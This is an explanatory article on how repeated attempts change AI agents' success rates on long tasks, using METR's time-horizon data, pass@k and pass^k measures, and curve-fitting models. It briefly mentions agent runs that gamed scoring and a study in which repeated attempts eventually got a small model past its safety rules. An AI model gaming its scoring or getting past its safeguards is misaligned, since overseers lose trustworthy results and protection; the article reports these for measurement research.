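# How repeated attempts change AI agents' success rates on long tasks

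## Success curves and the ways of counting several attempts

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a code editor or a web browser. A program called the scaffold carries out the model's commands and returns the results until the task ends. Researchers usually measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it, called human task length, regardless of how long the agent runs. An agent's success curve plots its chance of success against human task length. The curve starts near 100% for tasks of a few seconds and falls as tasks grow to hours and days.

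The best-known success curves come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. They show the chance that a single attempt succeeds. But a user whose agent fails can often run it again, or run ten copies at once and keep the best result, which changes the chance of getting the work done. How much it changes depends on whether the agent would fail in the same way again and whether anyone can tell a good result from a bad one.

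### How METR makes a success curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that took humans from one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds). A mid-length task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and one of the long ones is to make a trading simulator run 30 times faster (8 hours).

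METR measured task lengths by paying professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they could, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks. The people they hired were new to each task, and on a set of changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain that code. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a capable newcomer two hours, and an experienced employee might finish it in a fraction of that time.

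Next the agent attempts each task several times in separate runs, each with a limit on time and tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Kwa and colleagues made about 8 runs per task in 2025. METR gave 8 as typical in a technical note from March 2026, but 6 on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, whose log of updates runs to May 2026. Reviewers look for runs that gamed the scoring, and then each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task is scored on a scale, METR sets a threshold at roughly human performance and counts anything above it as a pass.

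METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, separately for each agent:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of success and $t$ is the human task length. The horizon $h$, or 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the fitted chance is 50%. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast the chance falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has a fitted chance of 80% on half-hour tasks, 33% on four-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. With the same horizon and a slope of 2, its chance would be 94% on half-hour tasks and 6% on eight-hour tasks.

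The same formula gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon, for instance, is $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, so the slopes of their agents lay between about 0.8 and 1. With curves this shallow, an agent with a 50% horizon of several hours still fails a fair number of tasks that take a person twenty minutes.

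Because one curve is fitted to short and long tasks together, its two parameters affect each other, sometimes oddly. In its March note, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. A few failures on trivial tasks had made the curve shallow, and a shallow curve extends to longer tasks.

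What happens to the several runs before the fit is the important step for anyone interested in repeated attempts. METR collapses an agent's runs on a task into one observed success rate, $S$, and chooses $h$ and $\beta$ to maximise

$$\sum_{\text{tasks}} w\,\big[S \log p + (1 - S)\log(1 - p)\big]$$

where the weight $w$ keeps large families of similar tasks from dominating. Suppose two tasks have the same length and the same weight. An agent might solve each of them in four runs out of eight. Or it might solve one of them eight times out of eight and the other never. Either way the two tasks together add $w[\log p + \log(1-p)]$ to the sum, so the fit returns exactly the same curve. For someone who plans to try again after a failure, these two agents could hardly be more different, and METR reports that real agents fall somewhere between them.

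METR's published curve measures the average chance that a single run succeeds on a task of a given length. METR made six or eight attempts at every task, but the extra runs only make the estimate of each task's success rate more precise.

### Where the horizons stand in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published a capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks far longer than the old ones and finds that the exponential trend continues, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's reporting. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this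 length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal's figures come from The Information, so they should be treated as approximate.

Before that update, METR's suite had too few long tasks to measure the longest horizons well. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it then used. That suite had about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours. A logistic fit can only place the 50% point well if there are plenty of tasks on both sides of it, including tasks that the agent fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) shows how imprecise the estimates had become by the spring. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned readers on Twitter to take the words "extremely noisy" literally.

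The human times are also uncertain at that end. METR estimates that 80% of the lengths it assigned without a timed human run are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest labels are the most likely to be overestimated. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

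A different set of tasks can give a very different curve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's research tasks on their own. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. A curve through those points would cross 50% at a few hours, far short of a work week. Unlike much of the work in a research company, the tasks in METR's older suite are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check.

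### Counting more than one attempt

From here on, an attempt means one whole run at a task. An agent that runs its own tests, finds an error and fixes it is still on its first attempt.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, start from the task-level success probability, which is the probability that a fixed agent succeeds on an attempt at a single task under a fixed way of grading. Running the agent many times and counting the passes gives an estimate of this probability. The outcome can vary between attempts, but the probability stays the same. It can differ a great deal from the agent's average success rate over tasks of the same length.

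Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. Each point on METR's curve is pass@1 for tasks that take humans a given length of time. Most users want to know whether they will get what they asked for on the first try, and Milletarì and Kundu treat pass@1 as central because a user would rather not have to ask again.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at the same task succeeds. It tells you whether the agent can do the task at all within $k$ tries. Pass^k, with a caret in place of the @, is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, and it tells you whether you can count on the agent every time. For one task with success probability $p$, the definitions turn into two short formulas:

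$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Say an agent has a 0.7 chance of success on some task and makes three independent attempts. All three fail with probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$, so pass@3, the chance of at least one success, is 0.973. All three succeed with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, which is pass^3. The agent is therefore nearly certain to succeed if you need one success, but more likely than not to fail if you need all three. Both measures equal 0.7 at $k = 1$, and the gap between them grows with each further attempt.

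Pass@k became standard in code generation. In 2021 Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested a model that wrote short Python functions from descriptions, and checked each function with unit tests. A programmer who has the tests can ask for a hundred versions and keep one that passes, so it made sense to report the chance that at least one would. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline and have to follow the company's rules. An airline needs its agent to get the same request right for every passenger who makes it, because it can't rebook a passenger three times and keep the best version.

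Both groups also supplied a way to estimate their measure from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent passes 7 runs out of 10. Putting 0.7 into the formulas again gives 0.973 for pass@3 and 0.343 for pass^3. But 0.7 is only an observed rate, which varies around the true one. Because the formulas are curved, this variation doesn't cancel out, and over many repeats of the experiment the results average too low for pass@3 and too high for pass^3. The groups' unbiased estimators count combinations of runs instead. There are 120 ways to pick three runs out of the ten. Only one contains three failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120, or 0.992. In 35 of them all three runs passed, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.292. With so few runs either estimate can still be far off, but the errors average out over many repeats.

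Pass@k and pass^k are measurements, while retrying is one of two common procedures for getting the work done. A retry is a new attempt made after a person or program detects a failure. It starts clean unless the user passes on feedback, such as an error message, which may change the chance of success. The success rate with retries is how often the task gets done within a set limit on attempts. If failures are always detected correctly and every attempt starts clean, the task with a 0.7 chance of success per attempt gets done within three attempts with probability 0.973, the same as pass@3, and the first attempt is enough 70% of the time.

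In best-of-k, the agent makes all $k$ attempts and a selection rule picks the one to deliver. It measures the quality of the delivered result, which depends on the rule as well as the agent. Pass@k is the upper limit, since no rule can pick a success if every attempt failed. In the example, three attempts include both successes and failures 63% of the time (0.973 minus 0.343), and in those cases the outcome depends on which attempt the rule picks. A rule that always finds a success when there is one delivers a success 97.3% of the time. Picking at random delivers one 70% of the time, the same as making a single attempt.

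## What several attempts would do if failures were independent

Suppose an agent has the same chance of success, $p$, on every task of a given length, that its attempts have no influence on one another, and that the user recognises any success. The single-attempt success curve is then all you need to work out the curve for several attempts. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so pass@k at each task length is

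$$P_k(t) = 1 - \big(1 - p(t)\big)^k$$

where $p(t)$ is the height of the single-attempt curve at task length $t$. The formula holds for a whole group of tasks here only because they are all equally hard. Running the attempts one after another and stopping at the first success gives the same chance, usually with fewer attempts.

Take the agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1, and give it eight attempts. The results are arithmetic:

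| Human task length | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 99.6% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 83% |
| 22 hours | 8.3% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 4.8% | 32% |
| 200 hours | 1% | 7.7% |

Eight attempts would help most on tasks where a single attempt succeeds about 26% of the time, raising the success rate to 91%. Short tasks would gain little because a single attempt usually succeeds. On very long tasks, the chance of success would grow almost eightfold but stay small. The 50% horizon would rise from 2 hours to 22, and the 80% horizon would rise proportionally more, from half an hour to about 9 hours.

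### How far the 50% horizon moves

To find the 50% horizon for $k$ attempts, set $P_k$ to one half and solve for $p$:

$$1 - (1-p)^k = 0.5 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.5^{1/k}$$

To have a 50% chance of at least one success, an agent needs a single-attempt success rate of 29% with two attempts and 8.3% with eight. For larger numbers of attempts $k$, the required rate is close to $0.69/k$. An agent with eight attempts therefore has its 50% horizon at the task length where a single attempt succeeds about one time in twelve. How much longer those tasks are than the ones it solves half the time in one attempt depends on how its single-attempt success rate changes with task length.

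METR gives a formula for the task length at which its logistic curve reaches any chosen success rate $p$, namely $h(1/p - 1)^{1/\beta}$. Putting in the value of $p$ for $k$ attempts gives the new horizon:

$$h_k = \frac{h}{\big(2^{1/k} - 1\big)^{1/\beta}}$$

With eight attempts and a slope of 1, the horizon grows 11 times. With a slope of 0.7 it grows 31 times, because a shallower curve falls to 8.3% at a longer task length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's public data for the models with the longest horizons and found values of $1/\beta$ from 0.90 to 1.65. Across that range, eight attempts would multiply the horizon by 9 to 53. For GPT-5 alone, the fitted slope implies a ninefold gain on METR's first set of tasks and a 21-fold gain on the enlarged set.

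A simpler curve for the same data comes from Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

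Ord reasons that a long task consists of many steps, and the agent has to get every one of them right. If the chance of completing a stretch of work depends only on its length, a 60-minute task is as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row. Likewise, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model has one parameter, while the logistic curve has two. It predicts that the 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR had measured a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He also drew his curves over METR's plots and judged, without running a formal test, that they fitted about as well as the logistic ones, better for some agents and worse for others.

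With a constant failure rate, the horizon for eight attempts is $h\log_2(1/0.083)$, which is only 3.6 times the original.

Ord later changed his mind about the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The Weibull curve has a second parameter, the shape $\kappa$, that lets the failure rate change with task length:

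$$p(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

A shape of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a shape below 1 means that the failure rate per minute declines as the task goes on. Zhao cites Hamilton's estimates as between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. He noted that a better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Because the failure rate declines, agents do better than his first model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

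Extra attempts also help more when the odds on long tasks are better. With a shape parameter of 0.7, eight attempts multiply the horizon by 6.2. Across Hamilton's range of 0.6 to 0.9, the multiplier falls from 8.4 to 4.1.

The next table gives the number by which the 50% horizon is multiplied, for different numbers of attempts. All the entries are arithmetic.

| Attempts | Single-attempt success at the new horizon | Constant failure rate | Declining rate (Weibull, shape 0.7) | Logistic, slope 1 | Logistic, slope 0.7 |
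|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16% | 2.7 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 11 |
| 8 | 8.3% | 3.6 | 6.2 | 11 | 31 |
| 16 | 4.2% | 4.6 | 8.7 | 23 | 86 |
| 64 | 1.1% | 6.5 | 15 | 92 | 640 |

These gains are large relative to the pace of AI progress. If horizons double every 89 days, as METR estimated in January, a 3.6-fold gain equals a little over five months of progress, an 11-fold gain about ten months and a 31-fold gain more than a year. However, Milletarì and Kundu stress that pass@k describes repeated attempts by the agent as it is now, and neither predicts nor limits how well the agent would do after more training.

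### Why the curves disagree

Doubling the number of attempts roughly halves the single-attempt success rate an agent needs to reach the same overall success rate. The gain in task length therefore depends on how much longer tasks must get before the single-attempt rate halves.

If the failure rate is constant, an agent's success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one half-life. An agent with a two-hour horizon falls to 25% at four hours, 12.5% at six hours and 6.25% at eight. Doubling the number of attempts roughly offsets one halving, so it adds about two hours to this agent's horizon, whether it goes from 4 attempts to 8 or from 32 to 64. When the number of attempts $k$ is large, the horizon is close to $h(\log_2 k + 0.53)$, where $h$ is the horizon for a single attempt, so it grows only as the logarithm of $k$.

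The logistic curve falls much more slowly at long task lengths. With a slope of 1, the same agent's success rate falls to 25% at 6 hours, 12.5% at 14 hours and 6.25% at 30 hours. Far beyond the horizon, the success rate is roughly $h/t$, which halves when the task length doubles, so doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the horizon. For a slope of $\beta$, the horizon grows roughly as $k^{1/\beta}$, so at a slope of 0.7 each doubling of the attempts multiplies it by about 2.7.

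The Weibull curve with a shape of 0.7 lies between them. The agent's success rate on a single attempt falls to 25% at 5.4 hours, 12.5% at 9.6 hours and 6.25% at 14.5 hours. With $k$ attempts, its horizon is about $h(\log_2 k + 0.53)^{1/\kappa}$. The horizon grows faster than under a constant rate, but each doubling of $k$ still multiplies it by less than the last.

Under the constant-rate model, the horizon is shorter if the user needs every attempt to succeed. Eight successes in eight attempts at a one-hour task are exactly as likely as one success on an eight-hour task, so the horizon for pass^8 is an eighth of the single-attempt horizon. If one success in eight attempts is enough, the horizon is 3.6 times the single-attempt horizon.

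### How little the data say about the tail

The gain from repeated attempts depends on the part of the curve where a single attempt rarely succeeds, which is the part researchers know least about. METR warned in a January 2026 note that the logistic curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so its estimates for long tasks depend partly on results from short ones.

In Zhao's refit, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 11 hours and $1/\beta$ of 1.65. The fitted curve gives a success rate of about 35% on a 30-hour task, which is longer than any in METR's suite at the time. It falls to 8.3% at about 580 hours, more than three months of full-time work. So the claim that eight attempts would give this model a three-month horizon depends on extrapolating the curve far beyond the longest task in the suite.

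METR's experiment with the same model, in which it counted failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, makes the figure look even less reliable. The resulting horizons were 9 hours at 50% and over 2 hours at 80%, and a logistic curve through them falls to 8.3% at about 120 hours or less. By this calculation, a better record on quarter-hour tasks would cut the eight-attempt horizon to about a fifth of its length, even though the model's ability to do months of work would not have changed.

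For weaker models, the calculation only just stays within the range of the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, so with a slope of 1 its predicted success rate falls to 8.3% at 11 hours. In METR's enlarged suite of January 2026, 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, up from 14 in the first version. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the others. All the fits described here predate METR's update of November 2026.

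The published horizons also don't determine the shape of the tail. METR tried several curves besides the logistic, including the Weibull and the extremely thick-tailed Cauchy. Suppose all three pass through the same two points, 50% at the horizon and 80% at a quarter of it. Eight independent attempts would then multiply the 50% horizon by 4.8 under the Weibull curve, 11 under the logistic and 44 under the Cauchy. Someone who knew an agent's 50% and 80% horizons exactly could still misjudge the gain from eight attempts by a factor of nine.

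METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best, with the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions roughly tied behind it. METR doesn't list the Cauchy curve among those that did well, which is some reason to doubt the 44-fold gain. The choice between the Weibull and the logistic curve remains open. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, although the logistic curve fits slightly better. His own worry is about high success rates, where the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate.

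The true curve may not have any of these smooth shapes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) let the relation between human time and difficulty bend to fit METR's results. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and climbed steadily elsewhere. Their curves predicted held-out results better than a logistic curve with a shared slope on all twelve of their measures. An agent could therefore need far less improvement to raise its horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A weak agent would also need few extra attempts to cross that flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian add that tasks longer than today's may bring new flat or steep stretches, and existing curves can't show where.

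The tail is least certain for the strongest agents because their horizons are closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. The constant-rate model gives the most cautious multiplier in the table, 3.6. The 31-fold gain deserves little weight for any agent whose horizon is already several hours long.

### The three assumptions

The calculation assumes that all tasks of the same length are equally hard for the agent, but human time is only a rough guide to difficulty, and extra attempts don't help with a task the agent can never do. Ord raised the possibility of mixed difficulty in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao has since proved that tasks with constant but different failure rates can together produce a logistic curve with any slope up to 1. The calculation predicts the largest gains for shallow curves, which may be shallow because the tasks differ in difficulty.

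Even when the agent's chance of success on a task is fixed, its attempts may not be independent, because they can fail together. Zhao names two likely causes: shared computing infrastructure, and settings that make a model produce nearly the same output every time.

*The user recognises any success.* This is easy when the task comes with a complete set of tests. Otherwise someone has to judge the attempts, and an imperfect judge may reject a successful attempt or accept a failed one.

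## Why the same tasks fail again

METR's fitted curve would be the same for an agent with an independent 50% chance of solving any two-hour task on each attempt and an agent that always solves half of those tasks and never solves the rest. With eight attempts per task, the first agent would solve 99.6% of the tasks at least once, while the second would still solve 50%.

METR reported results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

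Suppose a single attempt has a 50% chance of success on each task in that remaining third. Eight attempts at one of those tasks almost always include a success, so pass@8 over all the tasks is 1/3 + 1/3 × 0.996, or about 67%. Four attempts give about 65%, and more attempts can't raise the rate above two thirds.

These thirds are rough. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's original suite, so at most 14 fall between 90 minutes and 3 hours. Six or eight runs per task are also too few to distinguish a task the agent can't solve from one it rarely solves. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail six times in a row 53% of the time. GPT-5 might therefore solve some of the tasks it never solved if it had 20 or 50 attempts.

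### The correlation between two attempts

Pick a task at random from those of a given length. Let $P$ be the agent's task-level success probability on it, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $P$ over all such tasks, which is pass@1. The outcomes of two attempts at the same task then have the correlation

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(P)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

If an agent solves a task with probability $P$ on each independent attempt, two attempts at that task both succeed with probability $P^2$. Averaged over tasks, this is $\bar p^2 + \operatorname{Var}(P)$, where $\bar p$ is the average of $P$. If the two outcomes were uncorrelated, the average would be $\bar p^2$, so their covariance is $\operatorname{Var}(P)$. Dividing this by the variance of a single outcome, $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, gives the correlation. It is 0 if all the tasks are equally hard for the agent, and 1 if the agent always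 solves some and never solves the others.

The correlation is all you need to find the value of a second attempt:

$$\text{pass@}2 = \bar p + (1-\rho)\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)$$

In the GPT-5 example, $P$ is 1, 0.5 or 0 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 1/6. Dividing that variance by 1/4 gives a $\rho$ of 2/3. Pass@2 is 58%, compared with 75% if every task had a 50% chance of success. After a failed first attempt, the second succeeds with probability $(1-\rho)\bar p$, or one in six.

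An agent can fail the same tasks again even if its attempts don't influence each other. Suppose a bag holds some coins that nearly always land heads and others that hardly ever do. You draw one coin and flip it twice. The flips are independent for a given coin, but if the first lands tails, you probably drew a coin that rarely lands heads, so the second will probably land tails too. Likewise, an agent's attempts can be independent given the task and still be correlated over a set of tasks, because a failure is evidence that the task is hard.

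For a given average success probability $\bar p$, differences between tasks can only lower pass@k. The chance that $k$ attempts all fail on a task with success probability $P$ is $(1-P)^k$. This function is convex (its graph curves upward), so its average over tasks, which is the share left unsolved, is at least $(1-\bar p)^k$. Pass@k therefore never exceeds the coin-flip formula $1-(1-\bar p)^k$, and for two or more attempts the two are equal only if every task has the same success probability. This bound assumes that attempts are independent given the task. An agent that learns from an error message, or deliberately tries a different approach each time, could exceed it.

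Failures also cluster by task in large datasets. Nguyen and Fithian looked at 26 models' runs on METR's tasks, grouped into sets by model and task. If METR's shared-slope curve were right and all runs were independent, about 60% of the sets would be unanimous (all successes or all failures), because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. The actual share was 83%.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 runs by coding agents on reported problems in software repositories. Across four combinations of model and scaffold, they estimated the correlation between attempts at the same problem at 0.71 to 0.82. If attempts are independent given the task, a retry after one failure would succeed only 18% to 29% as often as a first attempt. Part of the correlation reflects differences in the size of the problems. METR's GPT-5 tasks are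 all of similar length, which makes their 2/3 more striking.

Srinivasan and colleagues also trained monitors to predict whether a run would succeed from its first 20,000 tokens. Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same problem, the monitors ranked the successful one higher about half the time, no better than chance. The early part of a run apparently contains little information about its outcome beyond how hard the problem is, though this doesn't prove that the attempts are independent.

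One of the alternative curves that METR (2026) tried in March allowed for correlation between attempts but fixed it at 0.1, far below what METR's own description of GPT-5 implies.

### How failures leave the harder tasks behind

The tasks left for a second attempt are harder on average than the original set, because most of the easy ones have already been solved. In an example from *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026), half of the tasks have a success probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, so the average is 0.5. After one attempt at each, half of the tasks remain unsolved, and 90% of those are hard ones. The average success probability among the unsolved tasks is $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$.

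The same thing happens after every further failure. If $\mu_r$ is the average success probability among the tasks that reach attempt $r$, and $\operatorname{Var}_r(P)$ is the variance among them, then

$$\mu_{r+1} = \mu_r - \frac{\operatorname{Var}_r(P)}{1-\mu_r}$$

A task with success probability $P$ stays in the pool with probability $1-P$. The new average is therefore the average of $P(1-P)$ divided by the average of $1-P$, which simplifies to this recurrence.

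In Huang's example the variance starts at 0.16, so the average success rate falls by 0.16/0.5 = 0.32, from 0.5 to 0.18. It is 0.11 before the third attempt and stays close to 0.1 from the fourth on. By then almost all the tasks left in the pool are hard and alike, so the variance is close to zero and the average stops falling.

The agent's success rate falls on retries because later attempts go mostly to tasks it is unlikely to complete. The agent hasn't become worse, and its attempts don't interfere with one another, though the falling rate alone could suggest either. Huang focuses mainly on what this means for cost.

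The correlation in this example is 0.64 and pass@2 is 59%, both almost the same as in the GPT-5 example. But pass@8 is 78%, compared with 67% there. The correlation determines only how much the second attempt helps, while pass@8 also depends on whether the hard tasks have a 10% chance of success on each attempt or no chance.

### What many attempts leave unsolved

If an agent has a small probability $p$ of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is about $e^{-pk}$, which shrinks exponentially with $k$. In a set of tasks with different success probabilities, the share left unsolved shrinks much more slowly. After $k$ attempts, most of the unsolved tasks have success probabilities below roughly $1/k$, so the unsolved share depends on how many such tasks the set contained.

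Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this produces a power law for large $k$ if the density of tasks with success probability $p$ behaves like $p^{b-1}$ near $p = 0$, for some positive $b$. The share of tasks still unsolved after $k$ attempts then falls in proportion to $k^{-b}$. Under mild further assumptions, the converse also holds. When $b$ is below 1, the density rises as $p$ approaches zero, so many tasks have success probabilities close to zero. The smaller $b$ is, the more of these tasks there are and the more slowly the unsolved share falls.

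A test of this idea used Pythia, a family of open language models, on 128 problems from the MATH mathematics benchmark. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average failure rate across problems followed a power law.

In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) reached the same result by assuming that failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Fitting this model to results on math and coding problems gave an exponent of about 0.35. At that rate, halving the unsolved share takes about seven times as many attempts, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 700 times as many. The math results in both papers come from the same experiments, and the problems were short, so the exponent may well be different for long agent tasks.

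The unsolved share follows a power law only if the agent has a very small but nonzero chance of solving some tasks. If some tasks are impossible for the agent, the unsolved share levels off at the share of those tasks, so Levi's formula includes a ceiling on the solved share. Without a tail of very hard tasks, the unsolved share falls faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of repeated attempts to make Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, break its safety rules, where every prompt eventually worked and no power law appeared.

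The next table compares four sets of tasks that all have a single-attempt success rate of 50%. The beta column uses a smooth distribution chosen so that, in six runs per task, a third of the tasks succeed every time and a third never do, the pattern METR described for GPT-5. All entries are calculated rather than measured.

| Attempts | Every task a coin flip | Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | Thirds at 1, 0.5 and 0 | Beta distribution |
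|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% | 58% | 57% |
| 4 | 94% | 67% | 65% | 64% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 78% | 67% | 69% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 67% | 80% |

The last two columns fit METR's description of GPT-5 about equally well. They agree to within two points up to eight attempts, but are 13 points apart at 64. So we can use METR's figures to predict the effect of a handful of attempts on such tasks, but not the effect of dozens.

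Levi also fitted a model in which all tasks are equally hard but attempts are correlated, so each new attempt counts for less than the one before. In this model, $k$ attempts count as only $1 + 2^{-\kappa} + \dots + k^{-\kappa}$ independent ones, where $\kappa$ sets how quickly the contribution of each new attempt shrinks. With $\kappa = 1$, eight attempts count as about 2.7. The model matched the same pass@k results well once $k$ was large, so a pass@k curve alone can't show whether tasks differ in difficulty or attempts are correlated. The difference matters because a user can do something about attempts that are too alike.

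### How much difficulty varies at one length

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how much tasks that take humans the same time differ in difficulty for AI models. He used item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Moss treated the AI models as students and METR's tasks as questions. He modeled each task's difficulty as rising with the logarithm of human time, plus a random amount for that task.

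That random amount was large. A task one standard deviation harder than expected was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. A one-hour task could easily be as hard for a model as a typical task of nearly five hours, or as easy as a typical 13-minute task. At two standard deviations, the factor is more than 20.

In comments under the post, METR staff questioned the size of Moss's figure. They pointed out that many tasks have few or no timed human runs, so the recorded lengths are noisy. A statistician who works with METR suspected that the figure was too high because it included tasks whose lengths were only estimated. An error in a task's length makes the task look unexpectedly hard or easy, and the analysis counts the error as a difference in difficulty.

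The dispute matters for the 80% horizon. For one recent model, METR's value was 42 minutes, while Moss's was about 5 minutes after he averaged over easy and hard tasks. The statistician's own model distinguished measured task lengths from estimated ones and gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss replied that noise in the estimated lengths would explain the gap if most of the lengths were rough guesses.

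METR's March note modelled the error in an estimated task length as a random factor, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 2.9. If Moss's spread contains all of that noise, removing it gives a rough corrected factor of about 3.1 instead of 4.7. This probably overcorrects for the suite as a whole, since most tasks have measured times, but few of the longest ones do. Even with a factor of 3, the same agent can have very different chances of success on two tasks of the same length.

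### The curve for tasks of equal difficulty

Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length make the fitted success curve shallower. Suppose an agent solves every task below a certain difficulty and none above it. Among tasks of typical difficulty for their length, its success rate drops from 100% to 0% at some length. The drop comes at a shorter length for unusually hard tasks and at a longer length for easy ones, so the average over all tasks falls gradually. Applying the coin-flip formula to this average would predict a large gain from retries, but there would be no gain because the agent would fail the same tasks every time.

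Real agents are less extreme, and a small model shows how far the gain shrinks. Suppose the success probability on a task is

$$P = \sigma\big(b(\log h - \log t - \varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the task's unexplained difficulty, expressed as a change in the logarithm of its length, and $b$ is the task-level slope. The task-level slope is the slope of the curve for tasks that share the same $\varepsilon$. Let $\varepsilon$ follow a bell curve with Moss's spread, a factor of 4.7 per standard deviation, and take $b = 2$. This slope is an assumption, because METR's plots show only the average over easy and hard tasks.

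A single logistic curve fitted to all of these tasks has a slope of about 0.96, within the range that Kwa and colleagues found for real agents. With that slope in the coin-flip formula, eight attempts seem to make the 50% horizon 12 times as long.

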